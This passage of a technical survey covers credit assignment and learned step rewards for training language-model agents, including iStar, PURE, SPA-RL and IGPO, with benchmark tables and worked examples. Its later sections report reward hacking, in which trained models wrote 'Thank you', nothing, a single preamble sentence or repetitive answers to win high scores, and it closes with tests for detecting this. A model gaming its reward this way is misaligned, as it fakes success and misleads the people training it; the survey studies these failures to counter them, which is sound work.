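L = −log σ( r(τ⁺) − r(τ⁻) )

This is DPO applied to whole attempts. It needs only a judgement of which attempt was better, so it also works when the outcome is a score instead of a success or failure.

iStar trains the reward model and the policy alternately. Zhang's survey lists iStar among the methods that train no additional model, but Liu and colleagues train π_φ as a separate network and suggest merging it with the policy in future work.

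To update the policy, iStar subtracts the mean of all the turn rewards in the group and divides by their standard deviation. It then adds the result to the attempt's advantage:

A(aₜ) = A_attempt + α A_turn

In the lamp example, let α = 0.5 and suppose the good search scores one standard deviation above the average turn and the useless page scores one below. In the successful attempt, the search now gets 1.73 + 0.5 = 2.23 and the useless page gets 1.73 − 0.5 = 1.23. In the failed attempt that began with the same search, the search gets −0.58 + 0.5 = −0.08, so the update hardly discourages it. Unlike PRIME, iStar does not add the rewards of later turns.

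Liu and colleagues used two tasks with clear outcomes. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shop and buys an item that matches an instruction. In VisualSokoban, it looks at pictures of a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push may be impossible to undo. The agents started from versions of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs, with the variation between runs:

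| Training method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

GiGPO compares the agent's actions in identical states across different attempts. iStar does much better than RLOO on both WebShop and VisualSokoban. iStar's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between runs on WebShop, but clearer on VisualSokoban. PRIME did only slightly better than GRPO on WebShop, which fits the argument that token rewards are too fine-grained for agents.

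An agent trained with iStar matched RLOO's final WebShop score after 105 training steps, about half as many as RLOO needed. This comparison excludes the computation iStar uses to train and run a second model.

The ablations changed one part of iStar at a time, with RLOO as the base algorithm:

| Version | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outcomes only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| The game's own step rewards | not available | 87.5 |
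| Turn rewards added to the outcome before computing advantages | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| A reward for each token | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| Full iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

The learned rewards helped more than Sokoban's own small per-step penalties. However, these results come from a single run, and the full method scored 2.6 points higher on WebShop here than its average over three runs, so the true differences may be smaller.

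The third task, SOTOPIA, is a set of conversations in which each participant has a private goal. GPT-4o rates the agent from 0 to 10 on how well it achieved its goal. On the harder conversations, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the agent, iStar raised GRPO's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these as gains of 14% and 48%, but they are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

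### Paying for progress and for information

Other methods predict at each turn how the attempt is going and reward the change in the prediction. SPA-RL (2025) trains a small network to estimate progress pₜ on a scale from 0 to 1. By Zhang's account, training pushes the last estimate towards the final reward, and each turn earns

cₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

This is return decomposition, as in RUDDER, with a network small enough to add almost no compute to training a language model. It shares RUDDER's weakness that the estimate may not change until the last turn.

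IGPO (information gain policy optimisation, also 2025) pays for what a turn reveals about the chance of success. Zhang gives its reward as

cₜ = log P(success | history up to t) − log P(success | history up to t − 1)

If a search raises the chance of success from 10% to 40%, it receives a reward of log 4 ≈ 1.39. If the next turn raises the chance from 40% to 80%, it receives log 2 ≈ 0.69, although the increase in percentage points is larger. The logarithm therefore favours turns that improve the odds of an attempt with little chance of success. A turn that lowers the chance from 80% to 40% receives −0.69.

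The probability comes from a trained verifier or from the language model itself, and the reward is only as accurate as that estimate. If a long but useless search result raises the estimate, the agent is rewarded for it. In both SPA-RL and IGPO, the rewards add up to the last estimate minus the first, so an agent can also gain reward by ending in a state that the estimator rates too highly.

### Why published gains are hard to compare

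Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, of which 56 propose a way to assign credit in language models. More than half of those 56 deal at least partly with agents. The methods vary widely. SWEET-RL trains a critic with access to the correct answer, which the agent does not have. C3 uses a language model to estimate how an attempt would have ended without a particular turn. CARL updates the policy only on actions where the policy was uncertain, and its developers reported matching full training with 72% fewer gradient updates.

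Their results are weak evidence about which method is best. Zhang checked 42 of the papers in detail and found that almost all compare their method with one that gives credit to whole attempts, but only 19 fully matched the model, the data and the training budget in that comparison. Only ten repeated the training to measure how much results vary between runs, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty. Papers on agents also rarely use the same benchmarks. For these reasons, Zhang removed the list of reported gains that appeared in an earlier version of the survey. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so the exact proportions may not hold for the whole field.

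### Step rewards at equal compute

Computing step rewards takes computation that could instead be used for more attempts or a larger model. In early 2025, Cui and colleagues observed that the leading models relied mainly on outcome rewards, and that DeepSeek had found process reward models too difficult to use in large-scale training. Later experiments compare step and outcome rewards more directly.

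Several results favour step rewards. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained agents to analyse data. Agents trained with step rewards answered 78.73% of DABench benchmark questions correctly and did better than agents trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only agents' choices became much less varied after about 200 training steps, and their reward stopped rising. The agents trained with step rewards kept trying different approaches, and their reward continued to rise.

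In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models started at 33.13% on GSM8K and reached 63.73% with step rewards alone and 53.75% with outcome rewards alone. A mixture with 10% of the weight on step rewards reached only 49.30%. A small weight on step rewards should not have lowered the score if they simply added useful information, so some of these differences may come from how the rewards combine or from variation between runs.

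*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found the opposite pattern in logic puzzles. Training on outcomes alone made the model worse at abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some facts. Giving 20% of the weight to a reward for correct reasoning steps prevented this. That reward compared the model's steps with a known solution, so the result shows that good step labels help, but not that rewards learned from outcomes do.

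These results do not settle whether the extra computation is worthwhile. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, tested this by giving each kind of reward about the same budget. They counted the computation for writing answers, updating the policy and running the reward model. The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters, trained with GRPO on maths problems. For each reward, they tried several ways of dividing the budget and measured accuracy on 250 problems from GSM8K and 250 from MATH:

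| Reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Correct final answer only | 70.8% |
| Final answer and format | 69.8% |
| Partial credit by fixed rules | 70.2% |
| Cheap imitation of a process reward model | 70.8% |
| Process reward model with seven billion parameters | 71.4% |

The process reward model's lead over the plain outcome reward is three problems out of 500, well within the test's margin of error. The budget also excludes training the process reward model. With so few training runs, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but the results show no sign of one as large as those in the comparisons above.

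Wilhelm and Kao used a ready-made reward model and problems that the policy answers in a single turn. An agent's attempts are longer and take more time to collect, so a reward that reduces the number of attempts could save more time for agents. Zhang conjectures that better credit assignment is worth the extra computation on long agent tasks, while on short reasoning problems the computation is better used for additional attempts.

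## How learned rewards mislead the agent and how to detect it

In Wilhelm and Kao's comparison at equal compute, a process reward model added little to a check of the final answer. A learned reward can also make the agent worse at its task while the training score rises. The reward may contain errors that the agent learns to exploit. It may change while the critic and the stored experience still reflect its old values. It may credit actions that accompany success without causing it, or lead the agent to keep repeating its first, mediocre successes.

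### Exploiting errors in step rewards

A reward model learns from a limited set of examples, and training a policy on its scores is in effect a search for answers that the model overrates. The way the algorithm combines the scores determines which scoring errors raise the training objective most.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a set of maths solutions in which people had judged each step. They then used its scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score, and gives later steps zero. To do this without changing the rest of the algorithm, PURE multiplies each score rᵢ by the weight

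wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then adds up the results as usual. When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step.

The following scores come from a wrong answer that the model wrote during training. Its first three steps only discuss how to approach the problem. The credits use T = 1 and leave out the baseline:

| Step | Score | Summed credit | PURE's credit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
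| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summed credit strongly encourages planning and discourages the attempt to solve the problem, so the model learns to plan and then stop. PURE makes every step of the wrong answer less likely, with the largest reduction at the first mistake.

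Cheng and colleagues measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Summed step scores, after 80 training steps | about 30% |
| PURE with step scores only | 49.3% |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| PURE with correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, even when the researchers supplied correct answers for a tenth of the problems. PURE stayed stable for more than 200 steps. On the MATH-500 benchmark, it reached the same accuracy as training on final answers in about 30% as many steps.

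But PURE with step scores alone also failed eventually. At training step 270, the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores each step from the text up to that point, so it can give a harmless sentence a high score even if no solution follows. The 49.3% in the table comes from the best checkpoint saved during training, so it does not reflect this collapse.

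Supplying correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept PURE stable in the main experiment, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. On the AMC23 benchmark, the combined method, which uses both step scores and final answers, scored 82.5%, against 60.0% for either alone. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods' averages were within one point of each other. The combined method also came first with two other base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

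Checking answers does not prevent all reward hacking. In another run, with the step rewards doubled, the model began to write long, repetitive answers that the checking program marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Using a detector to give such answers zero reward helped little, because the model began to produce kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

Summing the step scores also favours long preambles, because every extra step with a positive score raises the total, while taking the minimum favours saying almost nothing, because an extra step can never raise it. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports the second fault in a small language model trained on competition problems, with each answer scored by its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model's only output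 was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A perfect score for a sentence that solves nothing is plainly an error, though the low accuracy alone proves little, because such a small model could have solved few of these problems anyway.

The labels used to train the reward model also matter. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that exploitation began substantially later with a reward model trained without human labels than with one trained on them. The researchers trained a third model by ordinary supervised learning on labels from the unsupervised one, and the empty and nonsensical answers disappeared. This suggests that the labels, rather than the training procedure, made the difference.

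On this evidence, the best available protection against misleading learned rewards is to score each solution by its worst step and keep some verified answers in the training reward. PRIME addresses the same problem by retraining the reward model along with the policy.

### Old rewards in the critic and the replay buffer

Many agents keep past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. Each stored step includes the reward calculated at the time. If the learned reward function later changes, the agent trains on a mixture of old and new rewards.

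*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a bonus for reaching a new area persists in the critic's value estimates after the bonus itself is gone. With a step size of 0.1, an estimate still contains 35% of the bonus after ten updates. It retains more if the agent keeps replaying steps that carry the old bonus.

The clearest measurements come from agents that learn a reward from preferences between short clips of behaviour. *PEBBLE* (2021) recalculates every reward in the buffer each time its reward model changes, which significantly improved performance in a test with a simulated four-legged robot, averaged over ten runs. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) started with poor experience that it had labelled with zero reward. The agent performed worse when it kept those zeros than when it replaced them with the reward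 model's latest scores.

In both methods the learned reward replaces the task reward, so recalculating it breaks no shaping guarantee. A potential-based bonus needs more care. Suppose an agent can move back and forth between cells A and B, or go from A to a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.9. Both cells had a potential of 0 when the agent stored its experience, and both now have a potential of 1. The goal's potential is always 0. The total discounted reward from A then depends on how the agent treats the stored steps:

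| Potentials used for each stored step | Moving between A and B forever | Going to the goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old potentials for both cells | 0 | 1 |
| Current potentials for both cells | −1 | 0 |
| Old potential on leaving, current one on arriving | 9 | 1 |

In the first two rows, reaching the goal is better by 1, as it is without shaping. In the third row, every move between the cells earns 0.9, so the agent prefers to move back and forth.

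Bahrpeyma shows that which guarantees still hold depends on whether the agent stores or recalculates the potentials. If it stores both original potentials, Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for changing potentials still applies to the original path. If it recalculates both with the current potential, the older theorem for fixed potentials applies to each stored step, but the next revision of the potential changes the shaped problem. If it recalculates only the potential of the state reached, the terms no longer cancel and neither theorem applies. Mixing versions of the potential can also break the cancellation when an algorithm adds up rewards over several steps.

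The critic's target can keep changing even when the guarantee holds. If every stored step keeps its original pair of potentials, a training batch still mixes steps from many versions of the potential function, so the critic combines a reward from one version with value estimates shaped by others. Agents that learn only from fresh experience avoid mixed batches, but their critics still have to adapt to a changing reward.

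Published descriptions do not always make clear which case applies. Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential from a vision-language model's preferences and recalculate the stored rewards each time they revise it. They rely on the theorem for changing potentials. Bahrpeyma could not tell from their description whether they recalculate both terms, and neither possibility fully supports the claim.

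He proposes changing the potential only at intervals, holding it fixed for every critic update in between, and clearing or reweighting the buffer at each change. This gives up some stored experience. He found no controlled study comparing the options, so the choice still rests on theory.

Another solution for novelty bonuses is to add the statistics behind the bonus, such as visit counts, to the agent's input, as Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) do in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*. The bonus is then a fixed function of what the agent observes, and the critic can learn to assign familiar places a lower value. This improved results with several kinds of novelty bonus, including count-based ones.

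### Credit for correlation

A network can predict success from signs of success alone, so it may not learn the causes, as with explaining away in RUDDER. An agent trained on those predictions learns to produce the signs.

Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of a gain in learned reward depended on wording, using a process reward model from the Skywork family. Training raised the average score the reward model gave to answers on a separate set of problems from 0.246 to 0.641. They then had a language model reword the answers while keeping the mathematics the same, and the score fell to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning either, since accuracy on the training problems never exceeded about 4%.

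The same rewording lowered a larger Skywork model's scores for ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average. A reward model can therefore look insensitive to style until a policy has trained against it.

Sometimes no amount of recorded experience can separate correlation from cause, as in Zhang's example of the hidden coin toss. To make it concrete, suppose a human operator runs a machine with a warning light that is on half the time. She presses a button whenever the light is on and leaves it alone otherwise. The log records her action and the result but not the light, and every run succeeds. Two different machines could have produced this log:

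| Light | Operator's action | Recorded reward | Machine 1: reward for the other action | Machine 2: reward for the other action |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On | Press | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Off | Do not press | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On machine 1, pressing always succeeds and not pressing succeeds half the time, so pressing raises the expected reward by ½. On machine 2, not pressing always succeeds and pressing succeeds half the time, so pressing lowers it by ½. Both machines produce the same logs, so an agent that learns from the logs cannot tell whether to encourage or discourage pressing. More runs would not help. Recording the light would not help either, because the operator never pressed the button while the light was off.

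To settle the question, the researcher can restore the machine to its state just before the decision, including the light, and try both actions. On machine 1, pressing gains 1 when the light is on and nothing when it is off, an average of +½. On machine 2, the gains are 0 and −1, an average of −½.

Zhang states when such a test gives an unbiased answer. The restored state must include everything that affects what happens next, and the sample of states must match the one the claim is about. Both actions must be possible in those states. Both branches must then use the same policy, time limit, scoring rule and treatment of randomness. The answer applies only to that comparison, so an action may help a weak agent but make no difference to a strong one that can recover from either choice.

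Restoring the text of an agent's history may not restore the state. If every restart in the example turned the light on, the test would give +1 for machine 1 and 0 for machine 2, both of which would be wrong. For a language-model agent, the missing state might be a file on a server or the contents of a live web page. Even the model's calculations may differ slightly when it processes the same text again. Zhang therefore recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much the results vary by chance.

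When restoration is impossible, recorded data can still identify an action's effect if no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, and if each action has some chance of occurring in every recorded state. Hindsight credit assignment assumes the first condition, which the operator's log fails. The log would also fail the second if it included the light. Critics, process reward models and language-model judges may still be useful when these conditions aren't met, but their scores are predictions until someone compares them with an experiment.

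### Rewards learned from early successes

Some methods learn a reward from the agent's best episodes so far. This can help when the task reward arrives only at the end of an episode, because the agent gets a reward at every step for behaving as it did in those episodes. But it may also confine the agent to the first behavior that worked.

Gangwani, Liu and Peng (2018), in *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies*, store the agent's ten highest-scoring episodes and train a network to estimate how often the stored episodes and the current policy visit each state and action. The learned reward is

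−log [ d_π / (d_π + d_E) ]

where d_π is the estimate for the current policy and d_E is the one for the stored episodes. If the stored episodes visit a place four times as often as the policy does, going there earns log 5 ≈ 1.61. Once the policy matches the stored episodes, each step along their path still earns log 2 ≈ 0.69. A step that never occurs in them earns zero, whether it leads to a dead end or to a better goal.

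On simulated robots with one reward per episode, the method raised the average score from 252 to 2,996 for Walker and from 532 to 3,602 for Humanoid. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (Guo, Oh and colleagues, 2018) also improved on PPO with a reward learned from good past episodes.

Gangwani and colleagues then tested this risk in a maze. A region near the start gave 1 point per step, and a region on the other side of a wall gave 10. Eight agents that learned separately settled in the nearby region. In a second group of eight, an extra term in the updates pushed the agents' policies apart, and several of them reached the better region.

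This is weak evidence against the learned reward, because agents trained by plain PPO behaved much like the first group. The maze may have been too hard for their random exploration. The second group's success shows that more varied exploration helps, but not that the learned reward caused the trap. Tests on three simulated robots with rare rewards have the same limitation, because plain PPO also got stuck on two of them. The robot results also come from only three runs.

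More direct evidence comes from Devidze and colleagues' key task, where a learned bonus made it harder for the agent to leave a small distracting reward. The comparison changed the reward and kept the task the same, but it covers only one small environment, so direct evidence for this mechanism is limited.

Luck can cause a related problem. Suppose one action succeeds 40% of the time and another 50%, and the agent tries both equally often. If it stores only successes, 44% of the stored episodes contain the worse action, so imitating them gives the agent little reason to prefer the better action.

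The most promising remedy is to keep exploring while the agent learns from its successes, either by using several agents that must differ or by adding a novelty bonus. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) reports that self-imitation makes language-model agents' choices less varied. To counter this, its method combines self-imitation with an intrinsic reward and schedules the two during training.

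### Tests to run on a learned reward

The simplest test is to plot the task reward and the surrogate reward separately throughout training. If the surrogate rises while the task reward stays flat or falls, the agent is probably exploiting an error in the surrogate. This pattern appeared at step 270 of the PURE run. Researchers should measure the task reward on tasks they did not use to train the reward model or choose the checkpoint. This test cannot reveal a fault in the task reward itself. In *PEBBLE*'s experiments, a simulated robot earned the maximum benchmark score while walking on one leg, which only a person watching it would recognise as wrong.

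Late in training, the researcher can copy the agent and continue training both copies, one with the surrogate reward and one without. If task return rises in the copy without it, the surrogate was limiting performance, perhaps by rewarding detours or an early success. Both copies need to keep exploring, since an agent that has stopped trying new actions may keep the same behaviour even without the surrogate. A fall in return is harder to interpret, because the task reward may be too rare to maintain the behaviour, or the critic's value estimates may still include the removed bonus. Retraining the critic before changing the policy helps distinguish these causes.

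A third copy can keep the surrogate reward but stop updating it. Bahrpeyma recommends this comparison to find out whether the updates themselves help. If this copy learns better, the updates were probably disrupting the critic or leaving outdated rewards in the buffer.

Methods should be compared on equal budgets, so that gains from extra computation, experience or tuning aren't credited to the method itself. The budget should include the agent's experience and the computation for training and running the reward model, and each method should get the same number of tuning trials. If a researcher tries 24 settings that work equally well, the best one will still score about two standard deviations above the average by chance. Evaluating the chosen setting on fresh runs removes this advantage.

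When episodes can end early, any positive bonus rewards the agent for staying alive. A constant bonus is a useful control for this effect, and Zheng and colleagues used one for LIRPG. The constant should match the learned bonus in average size. If it works equally well, the comparison does not show that the learned bonus identifies useful actions.

To detect credit that reflects correlation rather than causation, a researcher can sample steps with high and low credit, restore the state before each, and compare the original action with an alternative. High-credit actions should improve the outcome over their alternatives more than low-credit actions do. The test needs many runs. When both actions succeed about half the time, 200 runs of each give a standard error of 0.05 for the difference in success rates, so an effect of a few percentage points would be too small to detect. Spreading the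 runs over many sampled steps can still show whether the credits are right on average, but not whether each one is right.
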